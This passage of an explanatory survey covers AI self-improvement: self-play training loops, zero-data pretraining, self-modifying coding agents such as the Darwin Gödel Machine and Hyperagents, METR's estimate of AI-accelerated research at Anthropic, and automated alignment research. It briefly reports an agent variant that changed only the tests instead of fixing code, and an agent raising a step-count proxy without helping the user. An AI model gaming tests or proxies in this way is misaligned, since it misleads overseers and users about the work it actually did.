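Liu and colleagues propose three changes to keep learnable information growing, one of which they call *asymmetric co-evolution*. Writing or checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can set useful problems for a stronger version of itself. The proposer and verifier then have to improve along with the solver, or the tasks become too easy and the checks unreliable. One way to do this is to have the improved solver write code and then turn that code into new questions. Training J-Zero's judge along with its solver kept progress going for longer than leaving the judge fixed, which supports this idea.

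Another remedy is *capacity growth*, giving the model more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks become richer. Without this, the model may be unable to distinguish new structure from noise. The evidence is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' own measurements, learnable information rose with solver size and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data.

The third remedy is to *seek outside information*. The proposer would use the solver's failures to decide what to look up, then write tasks that require what it finds. A fixed collection of documents helps less over time, because the loop eventually reuses the same material. This remedy makes the loop somewhat less independent, since people usually wrote the documents.

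A follow-up from September 2026 tests the value of outside data more directly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use the name "learnable information gain" for a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers. They then compare its average prediction error $\bar\ell$ on the next round's data with its error on the data it trained on:

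$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}).$$

If the small model predicts both rounds equally well, the new round probably repeats the old one. $C_t$ is therefore a useful test for repetition, but a high score doesn't mean the new material is worth learning. A round of random text could also score highly because it would be hard to predict.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The gain reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and the decline began in round 9. The table shows the results for 500 test problems, with eight attempts at each.

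| Round | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.4 |

Here the model became less reliable and also solved fewer problems within eight attempts, whereas RLVR usually raises pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The order of events is consistent with the loop first ceasing to produce new material, then damaging the model by training it on more of the same. The other methods compared, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, also improved, levelled off and declined over 15 rounds. More varied questions can apparently delay the decline but not prevent it.

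In all six methods, $C_t$ fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold raised average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the accuracy of each run's best version. The rule needs no answer key, but it only keeps the model from losing accuracy and doesn't make it start improving again.

To restart progress, Wang and colleagues added outside examples that were unfamiliar to the solver but resembled questions it had got wrong. This raised the mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7. The model could still learn more, but the loop's own data was no longer enough to improve it.

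### Do the proofs of 2026 break the ceiling?

The loops that stalled used small models. Meanwhile, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

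Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths between the corners of high-dimensional shapes. The disproof also passed Lean's checks. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

No demonstration of either result existed for a model to learn from. A model trained on human text can therefore solve some problems that people hadn't already solved.

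Yue and colleagues' narrower claim compares a trained model with its own base model. Testing it on the Riemann hypothesis would require giving Claude's base model the same tools, guidance and computation as Claude. Anthropic also doesn't train its models in a closed loop, so a success by Claude can't show that self-play alone would have been enough.

The proof does show why pass@k can be a poor guide to what an agent can achieve. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), confirmed a shorter version of 76,000 lines. A model that wrote each line correctly 99.9% of the time would have about a 1 in $10^{33}$ chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake, so no realistic number of fresh attempts would help. But it would make only about 76 mistakes, which it could find and fix using Lean's error messages. Real proofs are harder, because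 a bad strategy can't be repaired one line at a time. Still, an agent that can check and keep partial work can reach results it would almost never produce in a single attempt.

The proof also supports Liu and colleagues' reply about information. The Riemann hypothesis follows from axioms that mathematicians already had, so in principle the proof added no information to them, but deriving it was so hard that no one had managed it in more than 160 years.

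In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people still did much of the work that a self-directed loop would have to do for itself. Mathematicians had identified the hypothesis as important long before Claude existed, and Lean's developers wrote the rules for judging the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him "near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A closed loop has to find its own problems, and by the fifth round, most of the problems R-Zero found were repeats.

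## Can learning start without human data?

R-Zero, Absolute Zero and the other self-play systems for language models start from a model that has already learned from human text. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero instead started with random moves and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. People gave it the exact rules, so it could simulate as many games as needed, and every game had a clear result.

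Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But they say such agents never progressed from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems in the real world. For those open-ended problems, some researchers now hope to replace human data with computer-generated data, and others with the results of an agent's own actions.

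### Pretraining on programs instead of text

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small Transformers from random weights. One, the generator, writes computer programs, and the other, the learner, predicts the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. Neither model is trained on anything a person wrote or recorded.

The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Its memory is a row of cells that each hold one number. Its eight instructions move between cells, add or subtract one, mark the start and end of a loop, read a random byte and print. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even an untrained generator produces something for the learner to practise on.

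One program the generator found is `+[.L>]`. The plus sign puts 1 in the first cell. The loop prints the current cell, puts three times its value in the next cell and moves there. The output is 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on, wrapping round at 256.

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some older ones, plus slightly altered copies of programs that earned a reward.
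2. The machine runs them all and records the output.
3. The learner updates its weights to predict this output better.
4. The generator updates its weights to make well-rewarded programs more likely. A penalty keeps it fairly close to choosing instructions at random, which favours short programs.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But a generator can make any sequence harder to predict by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They decided to reward programs that would push the learner's weights in a direction they had already been moving:

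$$r=\big|\,\nabla L(y;\theta_e)\cdot P\,(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\,\big|.$$

Here $y$ is the program's output, $L$ is the learner's prediction error, and $\theta_e$ and $\theta_{e/2}$ are the learner's weights in the current round $e$ and in round $e/2$. $P$ rescales each weight the same way the training algorithm does.

Suppose the learner has only two weights, and since the halfway point the first has moved by 3 while the second hasn't moved. Ignoring the rescaling, a sequence that would push the first weight by 2 and the second by 1 earns $2\times3+1\times0=6$. Random bytes might push the second weight by 5, but they earn nothing because such pushes haven't added up to lasting change. A sequence the learner has mastered pushes neither weight, so it earns nothing either.

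### How well the learner predicts real data

The team tested the learner on web text, small colour photographs, speech, classical melodies, human DNA, formal proofs and source code. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, trained on up to 34 billion bytes and had a context window of about 4,000 bytes.

The score is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using the model's predictions, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct byte a probability of 1/4 needs 2 bits for it, and one that guesses evenly among all 256 possible byte values needs 8. The table gives scores for models with one million parameters. In the "shuffled rewards" version, the researchers assigned each round's rewards to the wrong programs.

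| Test data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 4.39 | 3.38 |
| Photographs | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |

Self-play did much better than random programs on every kind of data, so the learner picked up something that transfers. The reward explains only part of this improvement. Shuffled rewards still produced about three quarters of it on web text, though only a little over a third on photographs. Some other part of the system, perhaps the reuse and alteration of old programs, seems to account for much of the improvement.

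By round 512, the generator had also written programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared in 164 million random programs. When Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from different stages of the run, the learners gained more from later programs. This loop therefore kept producing useful material for longer than the loops that stalled after a few rounds, although it started from a much lower level.

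The learner could also pick up simple tasks from examples, with no change to its weights. When shown pairs of numbers and their sums, it first copied earlier bytes. After about four examples it got the lower half of each sum's binary digits right, and by eight examples it got the upper half right too.

### How far this is from ordinary pretraining

The small self-play model is still far behind large language models trained on text, which typically need less than one bit per byte, compared with its 5.34. According to figures for Wikipedia in *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026), a predictor that knows only how common each byte is would need about 5 bits. So on text, the million-parameter self-play model did no better than that predictor, though it had to work out the frequencies from the passage itself.

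More computation helped, and Cowsik and colleagues measured how quickly. They fitted the loss $L$ at each amount of computation $C$ with

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-b},$$

where $E$ is a floor that the loss approaches and $b$ is the scaling exponent. A larger exponent means faster progress towards the floor.

| Data | Self-play exponent | Published exponents for direct training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
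| Photographs | 0.066 or 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor, and halving the distance takes about 280 times as much. The exponents look comparable to those for direct training, but the floors differ, so self-play can approach its own floor quickly and still end up far above a model trained on text. The exponents are also rather sensitive to how the data is encoded. The two figures for photographs come from the same images with their bytes in a different order. The very high figure for DNA may partly come from learning that the data uses only eight of the 256 possible bytes, which a model built for DNA doesn't have to learn.

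Cowsik and colleagues explain the difference in floors by dividing what a model learns from data into two parts:

$$L = E + a_1 N^{-\alpha} + a_2 K^{-\beta} + a_3 U^{-\gamma}.$$

$N$ is the model's size. $U$ is the amount of universal structure it has been trained on, such as copying, recursion and nesting, which are found in many kinds of data. $K$ is the amount of contingent information, or facts specific to one world, such as how English spells "knight". The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase only $U$. The equation is an interpretation of the results, which don't prove it. Still, self-play, like any closed loop, can't supply facts from outside, and Cowsik and colleagues don't present their method as a replacement for natural data.

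Self-play may be more useful as preparation for training on real data. Researchers continued training a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters on real data. It converged after 320 million tokens of environmental sound, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random weights. For photographs, it needed 421 million tokens compared with 588 million. By the end of training, the two versions' scores were much closer together than they had been earlier. The token counts also leave out the computation used for self-play, so developers would save computation overall only if they reused the same starting model many times.

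### What people still chose

"Zero data" describes what the models' weights learned from. People made several other choices:

- The researchers chose the machine and added ten shortcut instructions to its language, based on patterns common in programs that people write. The tripling instruction in `+[.L>]` is one of them. The random programs used the same shortcuts, so these don't explain self-play's advantage.
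- They told the learner to predict the next byte, and settled on the generator's reward after trying several alternatives.
- They picked the test data and decided how to turn images and music into bytes. They also used scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so some information from natural data did enter the process.

Human knowledge about the target data also helps. Cowsik and colleagues compared self-play with training on text from randomly generated grammars, a source people designed to have the nested structure of language. The grammars worked better for text and code, while self-play worked better for images, music and speech.

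Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich took the idea of a designed source further by training a 300-million-parameter model only on sequences from random systems of a few dozen interacting variables, with a new system for every sequence. When the model then read Wikipedia in one of six languages, its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4. By then it had read a million bytes of human writing, about 200,000 words of English. It still fell short of modern language models. It did far better than the self-play models, but under much more favourable conditions. It was larger, it could read about 250 times as much context, and the researchers had chosen its training distribution for how well it transferred to natural language.

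The earlier *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) also found that a model could learn from random computation before anyone knew what its task would be.

### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton want to replace human data with experience of the world. They argue that imitating humans can make a system competent but probably can't make it superhuman in many important fields, since new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. They also argue that a strong agent will outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data. The data has to improve as the agent does, which happens automatically when the agent learns by acting in the world.

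Silver and Sutton mainly criticise what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. If a chef scores cake recipes only by reading them, an agent can't learn that an odd-looking recipe is delicious. The agent can learn this if people bake the cake and say how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call this kind of signal a grounded reward, and their other examples include exam results, the measured strength of a material and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

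People would still shape the reward. In one possible design, a user asks for help getting fitter, and a neural network turns this into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps, which the agent learns to raise. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback changes how the network combines the measurements, so that raising the score better satisfies the user. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning that the agent does by itself.

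This would require less human judgement, but the user would still set the goal and judge the result. A measured signal can also mislead. For example, an agent could raise a user's step count without making them fitter, and the user would have to notice. Silver and Sutton accept that correcting the reward over time does not guarantee that it matches what people want.

### Why start with human data anyway?

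The best reason to start with human data is that an agent has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. Go produces a winner even when both players move at random, so AlphaZero had a reward to learn from after its first game. In most tasks, random actions rarely succeed. An agent pressing random keys on a 50-key keyboard would type a particular 20-character command about once in $10^{34}$ attempts, while a model trained on human text might type it on the first try.

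Silver and Sutton's own leading example of learning from experience, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with human data. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. There is no comparable run without the human proofs, so we don't know whether it could have learned without them.

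Human data also saves time. A program can play millions of games of Go in simulation, but a health agent may have to wait weeks to see whether its advice worked. Silver and Sutton mention that this delay could slow self-improvement, and it is also a reason not to make an agent rediscover what people have already written down. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a short essay on a personal blog, adds that people learn much of what they know from others, through language, and argues that an account of learning built mainly on reinforcement leaves this out.

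Starting with human data doesn't necessarily limit a system to what people already know. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with human proofs, then went beyond them by practising with a proof checker, and solved new and difficult problems. This fits part of their argument, because the checker tests whether a proof is correct, not whether it looks plausible to an expert. The example doesn't support the stronger claim that an agent would do better without the human data.

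### The companies betting on experience

Silver left DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Six cofounders have since joined, three of whom worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

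Ineffable doesn't appear to have announced any research results yet. Its funding shows investors' confidence in Silver's record and the general approach, but it isn't evidence that the approach works outside games. Even in games, learning hasn't always started without human data. AlphaZero used none, but AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human players.

Sutton has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and cofounder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If they are right, self-written programs could at most give an agent a head start, and it would still have to learn about the world by acting in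 it.

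## Can AI systems improve the way they improve?

AlphaZero got stronger with every round of self-play, but its learning algorithm, which DeepMind's researchers wrote, never changed. The same is true of nearly all the self-play systems for language models. Skill∞ is a partial exception, since it rewrote its own instructions for improving skills. A system that can change its method of improvement might keep improving after a fixed method would have stalled, and each gain could make the next one easier.

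Most experiments on this question use coding agents. An agent's harness is a program, so an agent that gets better at editing code should also get better at editing its own harness.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for an LLM agent. For example, a new testing tool might help one model but hinder another.

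*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Its system, the DGM, starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. Only the agent's harness changes, while the model that writes the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same. Each of the 80 iterations has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
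2. The parent's records of its own benchmark attempts provide the basis for proposing one new feature, such as a better editing tool.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it attempts more, up to 200 for the strongest agents on one of the benchmarks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

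A simplified version of the parent rule shows how it spreads the search across agents. Suppose an agent's chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to its weight, which is its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the system is six times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

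On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best human-designed open-source agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the smaller set of tasks used during the search, so picking the top scorer had inflated its score by about seven points. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

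The DGM's changes to itself were fairly ordinary software engineering. It learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The evolved harness also worked with other models, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5%. An agent that had evolved only on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

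Keeping weaker variants helped. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

A second ablation tests more directly whether the DGM got better at improving itself. The original agent wrote every modification, so the agents in the archive could get better at coding but never wrote modifications themselves. On both benchmarks, scores rose at first and then quickly levelled off. This suggests that in the full DGM, agents that had become better coders also wrote better modifications.

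The DGM still couldn't edit the benchmarks, the model, or the rules for the archive and for picking parents, all of which its designers had fixed. A single run on SWE-bench also took about two weeks.

### What Hyperagents makes editable

The DGM depends on its task requiring the same skill as modifying itself. If the task were writing poetry, an agent could write better poems without getting better at editing its own code. The DGM also uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next change.

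*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by putting two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent's own code. The initial meta agent is deliberately simple. It receives the code, earlier test results and the number of iterations left, and its instructions let it change any of the code.

| Part of the system | DGM | Hyperagents |
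|---|---|---|
| How the agent does its task | Editable | Editable |
| How test results become proposed changes | Fixed | Editable |
| How the system picks parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| The tasks and their scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| The language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |

The first version appeared in March 2026. It improved about as much as the DGM on the Polyglot coding benchmark, although nobody had tailored it to coding. It also did much better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for robots.

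In the most interesting test, hyperagents that had evolved on those last two tasks built agents for a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They were still effective. To check whether the benefit came from carrying over a good task agent, the team transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, and the meta agent accounted for nearly all of it. The meta agents had invented a lasting memory and a way to track performance across generations, which probably transferred because both are useful in almost any long search.

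This is better evidence of a system improving its method of improvement than the DGM provides, because success at the original tasks can't explain it. But Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish improvement that is unbounded or speeds itself up, since the tasks were finite and the model, tests and parent selection were fixed.

### Agents that learn from each other

In the DGM, an agent learns only from its own line of descent. If one branch discovers a good editing tool and another discovers a good way to check its work, neither can use the other's discovery. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) instead picks two parents at a time and pools their records. Each parent sees both agents' past code changes, one failed task attempt from each, and the logs of those attempts. It then writes its own modification.

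The method, GEA, chooses parents with the score

$$\text{score}(i)=\alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}(i)},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is agent $i$'s success rate and $\text{nov}(i)$ measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets that the most similar agents solve. An agent with a 60% success rate and a novelty of 0.16 scores $0.6\times0.4=0.24$. One with a 50% success rate and a novelty of 0.36 scores $0.5\times0.6=0.30$, so GEA prefers it.

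GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a DGM-style system that produced the same number of agents. The comparison is fair because both systems switched to a stronger Claude model on the same schedule, for the last part of the run. Because of that switch, evolution accounts for only part of the total rise from 20.0% on SWE-bench.

Even with sharing, the best agent in a population doesn't acquire many of the abilities found in the others. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that in one GEA run, the agents between them solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than the best agent solved alone. The paper's method, population-centred evolution, examines how every variant handled a task before changing the selected parent.

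On one SWE-bench task, for example, six of 17 variants succeeded, ten submitted nothing and one changed only the tests. The records also showed that earlier modifications had given agents more retries, but this hadn't reliably prevented empty submissions. The parent's code let it finish without checking that it had produced a fix, so the new version added this check and a limited number of repair attempts. A single agent's record would have shown one failure, but not that others had failed in the same way or that more retries hadn't reliably helped.

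When both methods used the same DeepSeek models and the same rule for choosing parents, population-centred evolution scored 72.1% on SWE-bench, 3.2 points more than GEA, and used 36% fewer tokens. On Polyglot it scored 96.7%, 5.9 points more than GEA, and used 59% fewer tokens. Each method had only two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, but on both benchmarks the weakest run of population-centred evolution beat GEA's strongest on the search tasks. It also did better on tasks that neither method had used during the search.

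These systems all rely on test results to select agents. The DGM and Hyperagents favour agents with high test scores and few offspring. GEA and population-centred evolution combine the test score with novelty, which they also calculate from test results. A set of tasks that people assembled therefore determines which changes count as improvements.

### Faster research at Anthropic

At an AI company, models also help build the next model, so they can help improve its weights as well as the harness. The company's researchers are still involved, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributes.

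METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

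The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. It is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it's unclear how far any of this carries over to more complex work without clear answers.

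METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the information could speed up other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still say that it had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, so wishful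 thinking is an unlikely explanation. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

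Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. If growth in computation hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes labour $L$ and computation for experiments $C$. In a simple model where these matter equally,

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress}\propto L^{1/2}C^{1/2}.$$

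If $C$ stays fixed, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The answer depends heavily on the exponents. If labour's exponent were 0.7, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 3.7 times the labour instead of 6.3. Staff estimates of their own productivity are also weak evidence. Still, Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough that its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic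 also stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that it probably already has.

### Automated alignment researchers

METR measured a whole company, so we can't tell from its figures what the AI would have achieved without people directing it. In a smaller experiment from August 2026, AI agents did nearly all of the research except choosing what to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour in small open-weight models. The human researchers chose ten failures, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

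For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. They shared their code and results, so they could build on each other's methods. The rules prohibited them from using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

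Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a mean of 34%, and making no progress on one of them gives zero.

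The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to train an unfinished version of the much larger Opus 4.8. The trained model came close to the released Opus 4.8 on the ten failures, though this is weak evidence about its alignment more generally.

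For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The comparison between human-curated skills and those from Skill∞ was similar, because only the agents could practise against the tests.

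In a fairer test of human guidance, the agents started thirty runs from a researcher's idea. They did no better than in thirty other runs where they chose their own direction. In both sets of runs, the agents had read the human literature, so the result shows only that one more idea from a researcher didn't help, not that the agents could do without human research.

People's choice of benchmarks mattered more than their ideas for methods. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for a failure such as deception or sycophancy, the improvement didn't generalise. People had to decide which failures were worth reducing, find several ways to measure each one and make sure each measurement was sound.

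### Choosing what is worth pursuing

The same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which research to do. Experienced researchers scored AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences, and asked models to pick the better one in each pair.

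Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing, though it very probably did worse than a human researcher would.

Political science shows a similar split between designing studies and choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

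Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions about as well as human communities did, but were far worse at anticipating concrete approaches.

All three tests use human choices as the standard, which limits what they can show. A model with a better idea than anyone in the field would get no credit in IdeaTaste if nobody had published anything like it. In TASTE, a model loses a point whenever it disagrees with the experts, even if its choice would have led to the better result. The evidence that models choose badly is therefore weaker than the evidence that they optimise well.

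### Will better models close the gap?

The best case that AI systems will improve the way they improve comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark of one part of research judgement. *TasteVal* gives a model an open-ended AI research problem, and the model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent runs the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The score is the amount of computation a person needs to reach a given result, divided by the amount the model needs.

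Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The ratio of human to AI computation was 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), with 24 experts across eight tasks. For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If choosing a problem draws on the same understanding as choosing an experiment, AI systems could make a similar jump in choosing problems.

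Sherburn's own data give a reason for caution about the trend. Measured by the quality of the final result, progress has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. This measure can diverge from the one behind the trend if extra experiments improve results only slowly, because a slightly better researcher can then match an expert's result with far less computation. TasteVal also always supplies the problem to be solved.

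Another argument is that agents won't need human-level judgement, because they can make many more failed attempts. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. At that price, an agent can try a hundred mediocre ideas and keep the one that works, which is probably why human ideas gave the agents no advantage. But this approach requires a quick, trustworthy test, which many important questions lack. For example, no half-hour experiment can show whether a safety method will still work on much more capable models.

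Judgement might also become trainable. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising, but that safety researchers should turn more of their work into benchmarks so that models improve at it. Records of which past projects succeeded could provide some of the training data, but they would be slow to collect for new kinds of research and would start from human opinions about what counts as success.

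Fable 5's 60% on TASTE is one model's score at one time, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. Giving each new generation of models the same test would show whether their agreement with experts is increasing. But finding out whether models or experts choose better would require carrying out the proposals each side rejected as well as the ones it picked.

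## Do safeguards survive when an agent steers its own learning?

The tests and rewards that people choose also limit what a system can learn. Absolute Zero could practise only on puzzles that Python could check, and scores on a coding benchmark largely determined which versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine became parents of new versions. Whoever sets the tasks, the reward or the selection rule can steer a system without understanding its weights.

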